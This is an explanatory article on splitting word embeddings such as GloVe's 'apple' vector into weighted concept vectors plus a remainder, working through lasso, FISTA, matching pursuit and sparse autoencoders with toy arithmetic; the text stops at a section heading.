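# Decomposing a word embedding into weighted concepts and a remainder

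## What does it mean to write "apple" as a sum of concepts?

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Researchers compute these lists from very large collections of text so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The list for "pear" is close to the list for "peach" and far from the list for "parliament". The individual numbers mean very little, so nobody can tell from the 117th entry for "pear" whether pears are edible.

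One way to find out what such a list contains is to take it apart. A researcher treats the embedding as a mixture: a sum of simpler lists, each standing for a recognisable concept and each multiplied by a weight, plus a leftover that the sum fails to reproduce. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, print a well-known example for the word "apple". With the terms in descending order, it reads:

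apple = 0.42 "other" + 0.22 "mobile&IT" + 0.16 "fruit" + 0.11 "organism" + 0.09 "dessert"

The concepts named in the sum roughly make sense, since an apple is a fruit, people bake apples into desserts, and Apple is a company that makes phones. It is less obvious what the numbers measure, or what "other", the largest item in the sum, is.

### One vector for all uses of a word

The "apple" in this sum is a static word embedding, meaning one fixed vector (an ordered list of numbers) per word. Word2vec, GloVe and fastText, the usual methods for learning static embeddings, all rely on which words occur near each other. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of university lecture slides, describes a table with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary, where each cell records how often the row word occurs near the column word. "Near" can mean anywhere in the same document,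 or within a sliding window of, for example, four words on either side. GloVe (Global Vectors) starts from counts like these and compresses each word's row into a few hundred numbers.

Words with the same spelling are counted together. If "apple" appears near "pie" 60 times and near "iphone" 90 times in a collection of texts, its row has 60 in one column and 90 in another, but the table doesn't record that these counts come from different uses of the word. Each row yields one vector, so a single vector represents both the fruit and the company.

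A dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, has real sentences that use "apple" to mean either the fruit or the company. In one, "apple" appears between lemon and melon in a list of drink flavours. In another, an app is available on "apple and android mobile devices". The dataset labels each sentence with the meaning used, but a program that only counts neighbouring words has no such labels.

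Capital letters would help a little to distinguish Apple the company from the fruit, which is usually lowercase, but many sets of embeddings ignore them. Stanford NLP, the research group that distributes GloVe, offers two sets based on Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web. The smaller set, trained on 42 billion tokens (roughly, words), ignores case, while the larger, trained on 840 billion, preserves it. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the source of the "apple" line, used 300-number GloVe vectors based on Common Crawl. It says the training text was not case sensitive, so the vectors probably came from the 42-billion-token set. The paper mentions this to explain why the vector for "China" contains a concept whose strongest words include pottery, bowls and porcelain. China the country and china the crockery share that vector.

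Keeping capital letters would not have solved the general problem. Zhang and colleagues also found a "bedding" concept in "king", which people write in lowercase whether they mean a monarch or a mattress size.

Newer embeddings of this type have the same limitation. *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025), by Riley Carlson, John Bauer and Christopher Manning, describes GloVe vectors based on more recent text, including a July 2024 copy of Wikipedia, but each word still gets one vector. Even large language models begin with a single entry per word or piece of a word. In Qwen 0.6B, a small language model, "apple" is number 10504, and *MoME* (2026) lists both a cook slicing an apple into pie filling and a laptop lid with an apple logo under that number. A language model then computes a new vector for each occurrence of the word, which depends on the rest of the text. This vector is called a contextual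 embedding, and it is different from the "apple" vector in the printed line.

### Length, dot product and cosine

The arithmetic is the same for 3 numbers as for 300, so a toy example will do. Take a space in which every vector has three entries, and four invented concept vectors:

- technology = (1, 0, 0)
- plants = (0, 1, 0)
- cooking = (0, 0, 1)
- fruit = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "fruit" that is the square root of 0.36 + 0.64, which is 1, and the other three also have length 1. Multiplying a vector by a number means multiplying each entry by that number. If the number is positive, this can change the vector's length but not its direction. Adding two vectors means adding them entry by entry. A weighted sum combines these operations. For example, 4 times "technology" plus 3 times "fruit" is (4, 1.8, 2.4).

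In this toy space, the embedding of "apple" is (4.1, 1.7, 2.4), with a length of about 5.05. One way to compare it with a concept is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. The dot product of "apple" with "technology" is 4.1, and with "fruit" it is 1.7 × 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.8 = 2.94. A dot product of zero means that two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, as "technology" and "fruit" are here. Singh points out that the dot product is a flawed measure of similarity because long vectors get high values merely for being long. Dividing by both lengths removes this effect and gives the cosine, which ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). "Apple" has a cosine of 0.81 with "technology" and 0.58 with "fruit".

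GloVe gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the main word and one for when it is a neighbour. Training adjusts these vectors until the dot product of a word with a neighbour, plus a correction for each of the two, is close to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. The vector for "apple" therefore has to fit its counts with both "pie" and "iphone". A vector that pointed only towards fruit would fit the "iphone" count badly.

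A cosine can show that a word is fairly similar to two different things, but not which concepts make up its meaning. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to look for something better than the usual search for a word's nearest neighbours. That search gives each pair of words a single relatedness score, which can't show that "man" and "woman" are alike in being human but opposite in gender. They also found the vector's individual entries unhelpful, since in most embeddings a single entry has no clear meaning.

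### The model

Zhang and colleagues write the decomposition as

x = Φα + ε, with α ⪰ 0

where the symbols stand for the following:

- x is the embedding of the word, 300 numbers in their work.
- Φ (capital phi) is the dictionary, the whole stock of concept vectors. It is a table with 300 rows and 1,000 columns, and each column is one concept vector. Zhang and colleagues call a concept vector a word factor.
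- α (alpha) is the list of weights, 1,000 of them, one for each concept vector. For any one word most of them are zero.
- α ⪰ 0 is the condition that no weight may be negative.
- ε (epsilon) is the remainder, again 300 numbers: whatever one has to add to the weighted sum to get the embedding exactly.

Φα is shorthand for a weighted sum. If φ₁ is the first concept vector and α₁ its weight, and so on, the equation becomes

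x = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₁₀₀₀φ₁₀₀₀ + ε

In the toy space, the weights 4 for "technology" and 3 for "fruit" give the sum (4, 1.8, 2.4). The embedding of "apple" is (4.1, 1.7, 2.4), so the remainder is the difference, (0.1, −0.1, 0). Its length is 0.14, about 3 per cent of the length of the embedding.

The condition on α means that each concept is either absent or present to some degree. For example, a sum can't include "vegetable" with a weight of −2. The concept vectors can still have negative entries, so two concepts may contribute opposite signs to some of the 300 entries.

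A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more vectors than the space has dimensions, such as 1,000 concept vectors in 300 dimensions. The toy dictionary is also overcomplete, with four vectors in three dimensions, so the same vector can be written as different sums. For example, (4, 1.8, 2.4) equals 4 "technology" + 3 "fruit", but it also equals 4 "technology" + 1.8 "plants" + 2.4 "cooking", and there are infinitely many mixtures in between. Arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. Sparsity, the requirement that a sum use only a few concepts, favours the version with two. A dictionary of 1,000 concept vectors leaves far more freedom in choosing the weights, so without this requirement a word's weights would mean very little.

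Sparsity also explains part of the remainder. In the toy space, 4.1 "technology" + 1.7 "plants" + 2.4 "cooking" equals the embedding, with no remainder. But that sum needs a third concept and leaves out "fruit", which is the one a reader would want to see. The sparse sum has a small remainder but uses fewer concepts, and a setting in the calculation of the weights controls this tradeoff. The remainder therefore depends on both the dictionary and the weights.

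A concept's weight reflects what it contributes alongside the other concepts, so it can differ from the concept's similarity to the word. The dot product of the toy "apple" with "plants" is 1.7, but "plants" has a weight of zero in the sparse sum. The "fruit" vector points partly towards "plants", so 3 times "fruit" already contributes 1.8 in that direction, slightly more than the 1.7 in the embedding. A concept can therefore be missing from the sum and still be related to the word.

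Zhang and colleagues assume that the entries of ε are small relative to x and are independent Gaussian noise, meaning random errors that follow a bell curve and are unrelated to one another. These assumptions make the model workable, but a real remainder might also contain something meaningful.

### Shares or weights?

Yun and colleagues use the "apple" line to illustrate earlier findings, including those of Zhang and colleagues, rather than to report a result of their own experiments. They then propose that the same equation holds for the contextual embeddings in BERT, a language model. The 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues has a figure that decomposes several GloVe vectors, including "apple", and its text lists four major concepts for the word: "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism". The last three also appear in the printed line. "Technology" is very probably the same concept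 vector as "mobile&IT", the name Zhang and colleagues use in their list of examples for a concept whose strongest words are ipad, iphone, ios, itunes and apple.

The words in quotation marks are labels that people have given to concept vectors, so "fruit" in the line stands for a concept vector, not the embedding of the word "fruit". The word closest to that vector is "peaches", with a similarity of 0.80 (evidently a cosine), so no word in the vocabulary matches it exactly.

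The five numbers look like weights, the α of the model. But they add up to exactly one:

0.09 + 0.11 + 0.16 + 0.22 + 0.42 = 1.00

Nothing in the model requires weights to do this, and five rounded numbers are unlikely to do it by accident, so they look like shares of a total.

The vector lengths that Zhang and colleagues report make the case much stronger. Their concept vectors all have length 1, and their word vectors have an average length of 7.2. A sum of vectors is never longer than the lengths of its parts added together. If the raw weights of a word add up to 1, the weighted sum of concept vectors therefore has a length of at most 1. For a word of average length, the remainder would need a length of at least 6.2, about 86 per cent of the word's length, but the model assumes that the remainder is small. Zhang and colleagues don't give the length of "apple", so it could be an exception,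 but its vector would have to be about a seventh as long as the average.

Two other figures in the papers fit this, since both are far larger than 0.09. When Zhang and colleagues add a concept to a word by hand to see where the word moves, they multiply the concept vector by 4 to make its length comparable to a word's. Yun and colleagues, who use BERT's longer lists (768 numbers each), report a raw weight of 9.5 for one concept in one sentence.

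Neither paper gives a formula for converting weights into shares. Yun and colleagues give none beside the line itself or in the appendices on their methods. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues mention a "factor proportion" that may change with the training text. For example, "king" has a clear "bedding" component in vectors trained on Common Crawl but none in vectors trained on Wikipedia, where mattresses seldom come up. The word "proportion" supports reading the numbers as shares, but it doesn't settle how to compute them. The 2019 paper does rescale the weights, dividing each by the typical size of that concept's weights across the vocabulary. This helps group related concepts, but it would not make a word's numbers add up to 1.

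The most natural guess is that somebody divided each weight by the sum of all the weights of the word. If so, the full equation behind the printed line is

x = S × (0.09 "dessert" + 0.11 "organism" + 0.16 "fruit" + 0.22 "mobile&IT" + the unlisted rest) + ε

where S is the sum of the raw weights. For a word of average length with a small remainder, S has to be about 7 or more, by the same argument about lengths. The raw weight of "mobile&IT" would then be at least 1.5 or so.

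Other formulas give other numbers. In the toy space the weights are 4 and 3, so dividing each by their sum gives "technology" a share of 0.57 and "fruit" 0.43. Another method takes the dot product of each weighted concept vector with the embedding and divides it by the embedding's squared length, which measures how much each vector contributes to that squared length. "Technology" then gets 0.64, "fruit" 0.35 and the remainder 0.01. Both methods are reasonable, and both produce numbers that add up to 1. Unless we know which one produced the "apple" line, we can't safely say that "apple" is 22 per cent technology. The line supports only an order (technology, fruit, organism, dessert) and a rough impression of the proportions.

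The largest named concept doesn't necessarily belong to the dominant sense of a word, because one sense can cover several concepts. A sense is one conventional meaning of a word, and the fruit sense of "apple" covers at least three of the named concepts ("fruit", "organism" and "dessert"). Their shares add up to 0.36, which is more than the 0.22 for "mobile&IT", the largest single named concept. Whether the fruit or the company dominates the whole vector depends on what is in the remaining 0.42.

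### What "other" stands for

The "other" term is separate from the remainder, which is the part of "apple" that the concepts fail to explain. If "other" were the remainder, the decomposition would leave more than two fifths of the word unexplained and would be rather poor.

The caption of the 2019 figure suggests instead that "other" consists of further concepts from the dictionary, which have weights in the sum but were too weak to be shown individually. Zhang and colleagues explain there that for lack of space they show only the major factors and leave the rest as "others". The model also supports this reading, because a share of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with a remainder that they assume to be small, and ε has no weight in α that could be converted into a share.

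If the four named concepts are the strongest, none of the unlisted concepts can have a share above the 0.09 of "dessert". It would take at least five of them to reach 0.42, so the vector for "apple" would involve at least nine concepts in total.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are seven unlisted concepts with shares of 0.08, 0.07, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04. These are invented numbers, chosen to add up to 0.42. A figure with more room could list the first two of them by name, and "other" would fall by 0.15, to 0.27. With room for all seven it would vanish:

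| Concepts listed by name | Their combined share | "Other" | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four in the printed line | 0.58 | 0.42 | ε |
| Those four and two more | 0.73 | 0.27 | ε |
| Those four and all seven | 1.00 | 0.00 | ε |

The last column never changes because listing more concepts alters only the display. The remainder ε is the difference between the embedding and the full weighted sum, so it changes only if the embedding, the dictionary or the weights change. In the toy example, a figure with space for one concept would show 0.57 "technology" + 0.43 "other", with "fruit" included in "other", and the remainder would still be (0.1, −0.1, 0).

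For the same reason, "other" is a group of concept vectors rather than a single concept, even though it appears in the line like a fifth concept. The group varies from word to word, so the "other" in "apple" and the "other" in "China" may have no concept vector in common.

We can only guess what the bundle for "apple" contains. Some of it may be grammatical. Zhang and colleagues found a "past tense" concept in "won", alongside "match", "award" and "sports", and a "comparative" concept in "big". They also describe a group of concept vectors that respond to singular forms, and "apple", as a singular noun, could well have some weight on these. They report that they could not identify just under a tenth of their concept vectors. Some of these have low weights on more than 10 per cent of the vocabulary, and a figure with limited space would leave out such weak, widespread components.

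The remaining 0.42 may relate to the fruit or to the company, and it is large enough to change which of the two has more weight. Among the named concepts, the fruit has 0.36 and the company has 0.22. The company would overtake the fruit if more than 0.28 of the remainder related to the company and everything else in it related to the fruit. If part of the remainder related to neither, a smaller amount would be enough.

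The 0.42 for "other" may include some of the remainder ε, but we can't tell without the missing formula. If "other" is the sum of the weights of the unlisted concepts, it includes none of ε. If it is instead 1 minus the four named shares, with each share calculated as a part of the whole embedding, it could include a little. With that second method, the toy example would show 0.64 "technology" and 0.36 "other", of which 0.35 is "fruit" and 0.01 is the remainder. Even then, if the remainder for "apple" is as small as assumed in the model, nearly all of the 0.42 would come from concepts in the dictionary.

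## How are the weights calculated?

Many sums can describe the same word, so researchers need a rule for choosing the weights. The usual rules give different weights and remainders. Finding a good dictionary is a separate problem, so we assume for now that we already have one.

The rules are easiest to compare on a word with a known composition. This example uses new vectors with four entries, which leaves room for two overlapping concepts and for something that the dictionary can't reach:

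- fruit = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- dessert = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)
- technology = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- the word = (1.6, 0.8, 2, 1)

The three concept vectors have length 1. "Fruit" and "dessert" have a dot product of 0.6, so they point partly in the same direction, while "technology" is at right angles to both. The word's embedding is 1 "fruit" + 1 "dessert" + 2 "technology", plus a 1 in the fourth entry, where all the concept vectors are zero. Its squared length is 8.2 and its length is about 2.86.

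### Dot products are not weights

The dot products of the word with "fruit", "dessert" and "technology" are 1.6, 1.6 and 2. Using these as weights gives the sum (2.56, 1.28, 2, 0), which is 60 per cent too large in the first two entries. The dot product with "fruit" is 1.6 because the word's "fruit" component contributes 1 and its "dessert" component contributes 0.6. The dot product with "dessert" likewise includes 0.6 from the "fruit" component, so the sum counts the overlap twice.

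"Technology" doesn't have this problem because no other concept in the dictionary points in its direction. Dot products would be the correct weights if all concept vectors were at right angles to one another, but a 300-dimensional space can contain at most 300 such vectors, so a dictionary of 1,000 must contain overlaps.

### Least squares

Least squares corrects for the overlap. It picks the weights that make the squared length of the remainder, ‖x − Φα‖², as small as possible. At that point the remainder is at right angles to every concept vector, because otherwise a little more or a little less of some concept would shorten it. This gives one equation per concept:

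fruit: α₁ + 0.6α₂ = 1.6

dessert: 0.6α₁ + α₂ = 1.6

technology: α₃ = 2

The solution is 1, 1 and 2, the weights used to build the word. The remainder is (0, 0, 0, 1). Its squared length is 12 per cent of the word's, but its length is 35 per cent of the word's, so a percentage for a remainder is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

If we remove "dessert" from the dictionary, the weight of "fruit" rises from 1 to 1.6, even though the word's embedding hasn't changed. This is because "fruit" now accounts for the part of "dessert" that lies in its direction. The rest of "dessert" moves into the remainder, which becomes (0, 0.8, 0, 1) and makes up 20 per cent of the word's squared length. If we instead keep "dessert" and add a concept "music" = (0, 0, 0, 1), it gets a weight of 1 and the remainder vanishes. We therefore can't tell from a weight how much "fruit" there is in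 a word unless we also know which other concepts were in the dictionary.

Overlap between concepts also widens the gap between shares of weight and shares of squared length. "Fruit" and "dessert" each have 25 per cent of the weight, and "technology" has 50 per cent. "Technology" accounts for 49 per cent of the squared length, "fruit" and "dessert" together for 39 per cent, and the remainder for 12 per cent. About 15 of those 39 points come from the overlap between "fruit" and "dessert", so any way of dividing them between the two is a convention.

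Shares of weight leave out the remainder. If the fourth entry of the word were 10 instead of 1, the remainder would make up 93 per cent of the squared length, but the shares of weight would still be 25, 25 and 50 per cent. Likewise, the shares in a line like the one for "apple" would add up to 1 however badly the concepts fitted the word.

### Why rule out negative weights?

All the weights so far have been positive, but least squares can also give negative ones. If the second entry of the word changes from 0.8 to −0.4, the best fit becomes 1.9 "fruit" − 0.5 "dessert" + 2 "technology". The weight on "dessert" is negative even though the word's dot product with "dessert" is still positive (0.64).

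A weight of −0.5 on "dessert" is hard to interpret. It also raises the weight of "fruit", which must cancel part of it. In a large dictionary with many overlaps, large positive and negative weights can offset one another in this way, and then none of them usefully describes the word. Negative weights would also let one concept vector stand for two opposite things. Zhang and colleagues show a "female" concept that has high weights for female words and a weight of zero for every male word they display. Without the condition α ⪰ 0, the male words could have had negative weights on the same vector, and the name "female" would describe only half of the vector's uses.

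Under this condition, the changed word becomes 1.6 "fruit" + 2 "technology". The other weights have to adjust too, so replacing the −0.5 with zero and keeping the 1.9 isn't enough. The remainder is now (0, −0.4, 0, 1). It includes the −0.4 because the dictionary has no concept that points in the opposite direction.

### Putting a price on weight

Requiring the weights to be non-negative doesn't by itself make the sum sparse. The most direct way to make it sparse is to try every small set of concepts and keep the best one. But there are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 concepts out of 1,000, which is too many to try for every word in a vocabulary.

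Zhang and colleagues instead use an L1 penalty, which charges for the total amount of weight. For each word they minimise

½‖x − Φα‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + α₁₀₀₀), with α ⪰ 0

where λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of weight. Statisticians call this kind of problem the lasso. At λ = 0 it reduces to non-negative least squares, and a higher λ gives smaller weights and fewer concepts.

The penalty produces exact zeros because even a small weight can increase the penalty more than it improves the fit. For a concept at right angles to all the others, raising the weight from zero initially improves the fit at a rate equal to the concept's dot product with the word, while the penalty grows by λ per unit of weight. If the dot product is below λ, the best weight is therefore zero. If it is above λ, the best weight is the dot product minus λ, where the two rates are equal. With λ = 0.5, "technology",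 whose dot product is 2, gets a weight of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

For "fruit" and "dessert" the equations are the same as before, with 1.1 in place of 1.6 on the right. Both weights come out at 0.69. They lose 0.31 each rather than 0.5, since a cut in one leaves more for the other to account for. The table shows the effect of several prices, including 0.3 and 1, the ends of the range that Zhang and colleagues tried before settling on 0.5:

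| λ | "fruit" | "dessert" | "technology" | "Technology" as a share of weight | Remainder as a share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.70 | 51% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 52% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 57% | 40% |

This systematic reduction is called shrinkage. It takes a larger share of small weights than of large ones. For example, a reduction of 0.5 is half of a weight of 1 but only an eighth of a weight of 4. The ratios between the concepts' weights therefore also depend on λ.

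At λ = 0.5 the remainder is (0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 1). Under least squares it was at right angles to all three concepts, but now its dot product with each is 0.5, so it contains some fruit, dessert and technology that the dictionary could have described. In any solution of the penalised problem, every concept with a non-zero weight has a dot product of λ with the remainder, and every concept with zero weight has a dot product of at most λ.

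The penalty can leave part of a word in the remainder even when a concept in the dictionary matches that part exactly. Suppose "music" = (0, 0, 0, 1) is in the dictionary and the fourth entry of the word is 0.4. At λ = 0.5, "music" gets no weight, and the whole 0.4 stays in the remainder. Interpreting a remainder therefore requires separating what the dictionary can't express from what it can express but the method left out.

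With shrinkage, the squared lengths of the weighted sum and the remainder also no longer add up to that of the word. Least squares gives 7.2 for the sum and 1 for the remainder, which add up to the word's 8.2. With λ = 0.5 they are 3.76 and 1.56, which together fall 2.88 short because the remainder still points partly in the direction of the sum. A remainder of 19 per cent of the word's squared length therefore doesn't mean that the concepts account for the other 81.

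The effect is milder but not negligible for real GloVe vectors, which have an average length of 7.2, compared with 2.86 for the example word. If a word used nine concepts at right angles to one another, a penalty of 0.5 would by itself leave a remainder at least 1.5 long, which is about a fifth of the length of an average word, or 4 per cent of its squared length.

A common way to correct the shrinkage is to use the penalty only to select the concepts, then recalculate their weights by least squares. In the example, this restores the weights 1, 1 and 2, but it can't recover a concept that the penalty removed. Zhang and colleagues don't describe this step, so they presumably use the shrunken weights.

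### How FISTA finds the answer

There is no formula that gives the penalised weights directly for a large dictionary, so a program has to approach them in rounds. Zhang and colleagues use FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. The basic procedure starts with all weights at zero and repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the current remainder, x − Φα.
2. Take its dot product with each concept vector and subtract λ.
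3. Multiply the results by a fixed step size and add them to the weights.
4. Set any negative weight to zero.

The step size has to be small enough that overlapping concepts don't overshoot together. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), a study of recovering known dictionaries, derives the step size from the spectral norm, a measure of how strongly the dictionary can amplify a set of weights. In the example, a suitable step size is 0.625. "Fruit" and "dessert" then both reach 0.69 in the first round because their dot products happen to be equal, while "technology" rises to 0.94, 1.29, 1.42 and 1.47 over the first four rounds as it approaches 1.5.

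FISTA adds momentum by starting each round slightly beyond the current weights, in the direction they last moved. This considerably reduces the number of rounds needed. Zhang and colleagues report that their calculation can converge within 500 rounds.

Step 4 matters because it makes some weights exactly zero. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a different iterative solver for 100 steps on vectors from GPT-2, an early language model. None of the resulting weights was exactly zero, but discarding those below 0.00001 left about 19 concepts per vector. Without exact zeros, the number of concepts in a vector can depend on a cut-off chosen afterwards.

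### Matching pursuit

A different approach sets the number of concepts in advance and adds them one at a time. In matching pursuit, the remainder starts as the word's whole embedding. The program finds the concept vector with the largest dot product with the remainder, uses that dot product as its weight, subtracts the weighted vector, and repeats with the new remainder. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, use this method with a cap on the number of steps. Their dictionary of concept vectors consists of vectors that a language model produced for other pieces of text.

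For the example word, the steps are:

| Step | Concept | Weight | Remainder afterwards | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | technology | 2 | (1.6, 0.8, 0, 1) | 51% |
| 2 | fruit (tied with dessert) | 1.6 | (0, 0.8, 0, 1) | 20% |
| 3 | dessert | 0.64 | (−0.38, 0.29, 0, 1) | 15% |

Each step reduces the squared length of the remainder by the square of the new weight, here by 4, then 2.56, then 0.41. The remainder therefore never grows, as Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. After each step, the remainder is at right angles to the concept just subtracted.

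With a cap of two concepts, the procedure stops after step 2. "Technology" with 1.6 "fruit" and "technology" with 1.6 "dessert" both leave a remainder of 20 per cent, so no rule based on fit can decide between them. If the second entry of the word were 0.79 instead of 0.80, the procedure would choose "fruit", and if it were 0.81, it would choose "dessert". A change of 0.01 in one entry can therefore move a concept's weight from 0 to 1.6, and a concept missing from a capped sum may fit almost as well as one that was included. The L1 penalty gives both concepts a weight of 0.69.

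Three steps select all the right concepts, but the weights of 1.6 and 0.64 are wrong because "fruit" was chosen first and its weight includes the whole overlap. If the program can choose a concept again and make negative corrections, further rounds move both weights towards 1 ("fruit" drops to 1.22, then to 1.08). The version that Costa and colleagues print looks for the highest dot product rather than the one with the largest absolute value. After step 3 the highest is zero, so this version would make no further progress on this word.

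Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids the problem by using least squares to recalculate the weights of all selected concepts after every choice. At step 3, it gets weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a remainder of (0, 0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to every selected concept instead of only the latest one. Each step takes more computation because the program must solve a small least-squares problem. The order of selection still matters because the program never drops a concept it has picked, even if a later choice makes that concept unnecessary.

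Unlike L1, neither form of matching pursuit has a penalty that shrinks the weights, which is an advantage. But the cap on the number of concepts is arbitrary, because the strongest concept it excludes goes into the remainder, however well that concept fits. Zhang and colleagues decided against a fixed number of concepts because words differ in how many they involve. They also rejected weights of only 0 or 1, since concepts can be present to different degrees.

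### When is there only one sparse answer?

All these methods would be more reliable if each word's embedding could be written as a short weighted sum of concepts in only one way. Whether it can depends on how much the concept vectors overlap and how many of them the word uses.

A vector can be written as a weighted sum of at most k concepts in at most one way if every set of 2k concept vectors is linearly independent, meaning that no vector in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If two different sums gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a sum of at most 2k concept vectors, with weights that are not all zero, that equals zero. This is impossible when the vectors are linearly independent.

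Checking every set would take forever, but a bound on the overlaps is enough. The mutual coherence μ (mu) of a dictionary is the largest dot product, ignoring signs, between any two of its concept vectors, all of length 1. In a combination that equals zero, the others must cancel the vector with the largest weight. Each of the 2k − 1 others can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so they can't manage it if (2k − 1)μ is below 1. Rearranged, the sum is unique if

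k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the example, μ is 0.6, so the condition guarantees a unique answer only for a single concept. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, though, and here there is only one exact answer anyway because the three vectors are linearly independent.

For a dictionary the size of Zhang and colleagues', the guarantee is weak. The Welch bound implies that 1,000 vectors in 300 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap (absolute dot product) of at least 0.048, even in the best arrangement. At that overlap, the formula covers sums of up to 10 concepts. The line for "apple" probably involves at least nine, and a dictionary learned from language is unlikely to be close to the best arrangement. Zhang and colleagues report that several of their concept vectors can have similar meanings. A single pair with an overlap of 0.3 would reduce the guarantee to sums of two concepts.

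Mutual coherence is a crude measure because it depends only on the pair of concepts with the largest overlap. Costa and colleagues also use the Babel function, which is the largest total overlap between one concept and any group of others of a given size. They cite earlier work showing that matching pursuit can find the right concepts in a dictionary with high overlaps if the high overlaps are confined to small groups. One would expect words to be closer to this case, since "fruit" overlaps with "dessert" much more than with "past tense".

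Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives less restrictive results. According to O'Neill and colleagues, recovery is possible when the number of dimensions exceeds roughly k log(N/k), where k is the number of concepts used and N is the number in the dictionary. For nine concepts out of 1,000 this is about 42, well below 300. However, the formula leaves out a constant, and it assumes that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, which means roughly that any small set of its vectors behaves almost as if they were at right angles. Random vectors usually have this property, but a dictionary with several kinds of food may not, because related concepts can have similar vectors.

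These results apply most directly when the sum fits exactly. When there is a remainder, two different short sums can fit almost equally well, as "fruit" and "dessert" did. The L1 problem may have several equally good sets of weights, but they all produce the same weighted sum, so the remainder is unique for a given dictionary and λ.

### Calculating the weights in one pass

FISTA and matching pursuit solve a new problem for every vector. This is practical for static embeddings, because each word's vector only has to be decomposed once. Language models produce a new vector for every word they process, so researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders for them. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the vector by a table of learned numbers, adds a constant for each concept and applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative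 results into zeros. This produces the list of weights. The decoder contains the dictionary and uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of its concept vectors.

The encoder's numbers can differ from the concept vectors, so it can calculate weights more accurately than plain dot products do. In the four-dimensional example, it could calculate "fruit" as the first entry minus 0.75 times the second and get exactly 1. This correction works because there are fewer concepts than dimensions. With more concepts than dimensions, no fixed correction works for every vector, because the amount to subtract from one concept depends on which others are present.

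Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, compare this to finding wet grass. Either rain or a sprinkler could explain it. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so, although the grass is as wet as before. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Vafaii and colleagues prove that an encoder with one fixed projection per concept can't fully reproduce it when concept vectors overlap. Their proof concerns the probability that each concept is on, and assumes that concepts are either on or off. O'Neill and colleagues prove that, for graded weights, an encoder of this type must get some sparse vectors wrong even where exact recovery is possible according to compressed sensing theory.

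The resulting loss is called the amortisation gap, the difference between the encoder's weights and the best sparse weights for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), a paper on image models, notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and well enough trained. O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time, and gave every method the true dictionary. The weights from an encoder with an extra layer had a nearly 10 per cent higher correlation with the true weights than the standard encoder's did. Optimising the weights separately for each vector gave the best results.

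Costa and colleagues built matching pursuit into the autoencoder. Their MP-SAE selects concepts one by one to match the remainder. It uses the dictionary for both encoding and decoding, so it needs about half as many learned numbers as an autoencoder with a separate encoder table. They compared it with four one-pass autoencoders on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 concept vectors, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better at every number of active concepts they tried. With 10 active concepts, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. It also reconstructed the outputs of four large vision models more accurately for the same number of concepts.

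The overlaps help explain the result. MP-SAE learned a dictionary with more overlap than the one-pass models did, but the concepts it combined for any one image overlapped less. A one-pass encoder can't reliably tell similar concept vectors apart, so it has to avoid them. Matching pursuit can keep both because it subtracts one before it considers the other. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper by the same group, tested this on 20 artificial concepts arranged in a tree, where three of the parents had three children each. When siblings overlapped little, only MP-SAE recovered the relations both within and between levels. When the correlation between siblings reached 0.9, all the methods did worse, and MP-SAE tended to pick one child per parent and ignore the rest.

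MP-SAE also works better when the cap changes than a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the highest weights. In a small language model trained on children's stories, MP-SAE's error kept falling as the cap rose above the 100 concepts used in training, while the TopK autoencoder's error rose sharply.

However, a short remainder doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones, because matching pursuit picks each concept to shorten the remainder. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* tested autoencoders that use matching pursuit on a language model and reported that they did worse than all the traditional ones at sparse probing, which measures how well one or a few concepts can predict a known property of a text. The post suggests that the lower error may come from degenerate solutions. The companion paper presents MP-SAE as a way to study certain kinds of structure rather than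 as a superior design, and lists the greedy selection among its limitations.

Vafaii and colleagues had more success with another iterative method, which outperformed one-pass autoencoders on sparse probing in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They changed how the dictionary is learned as well as how the weights are calculated, so the gain isn't due to the weights alone. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests the effect of the weights separately, by keeping a trained autoencoder's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. This hardly improves the recovery of the true concepts, because better weights can't correct concept vectors that point in the wrong directions.

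## Where do the concept vectors and their names come from?

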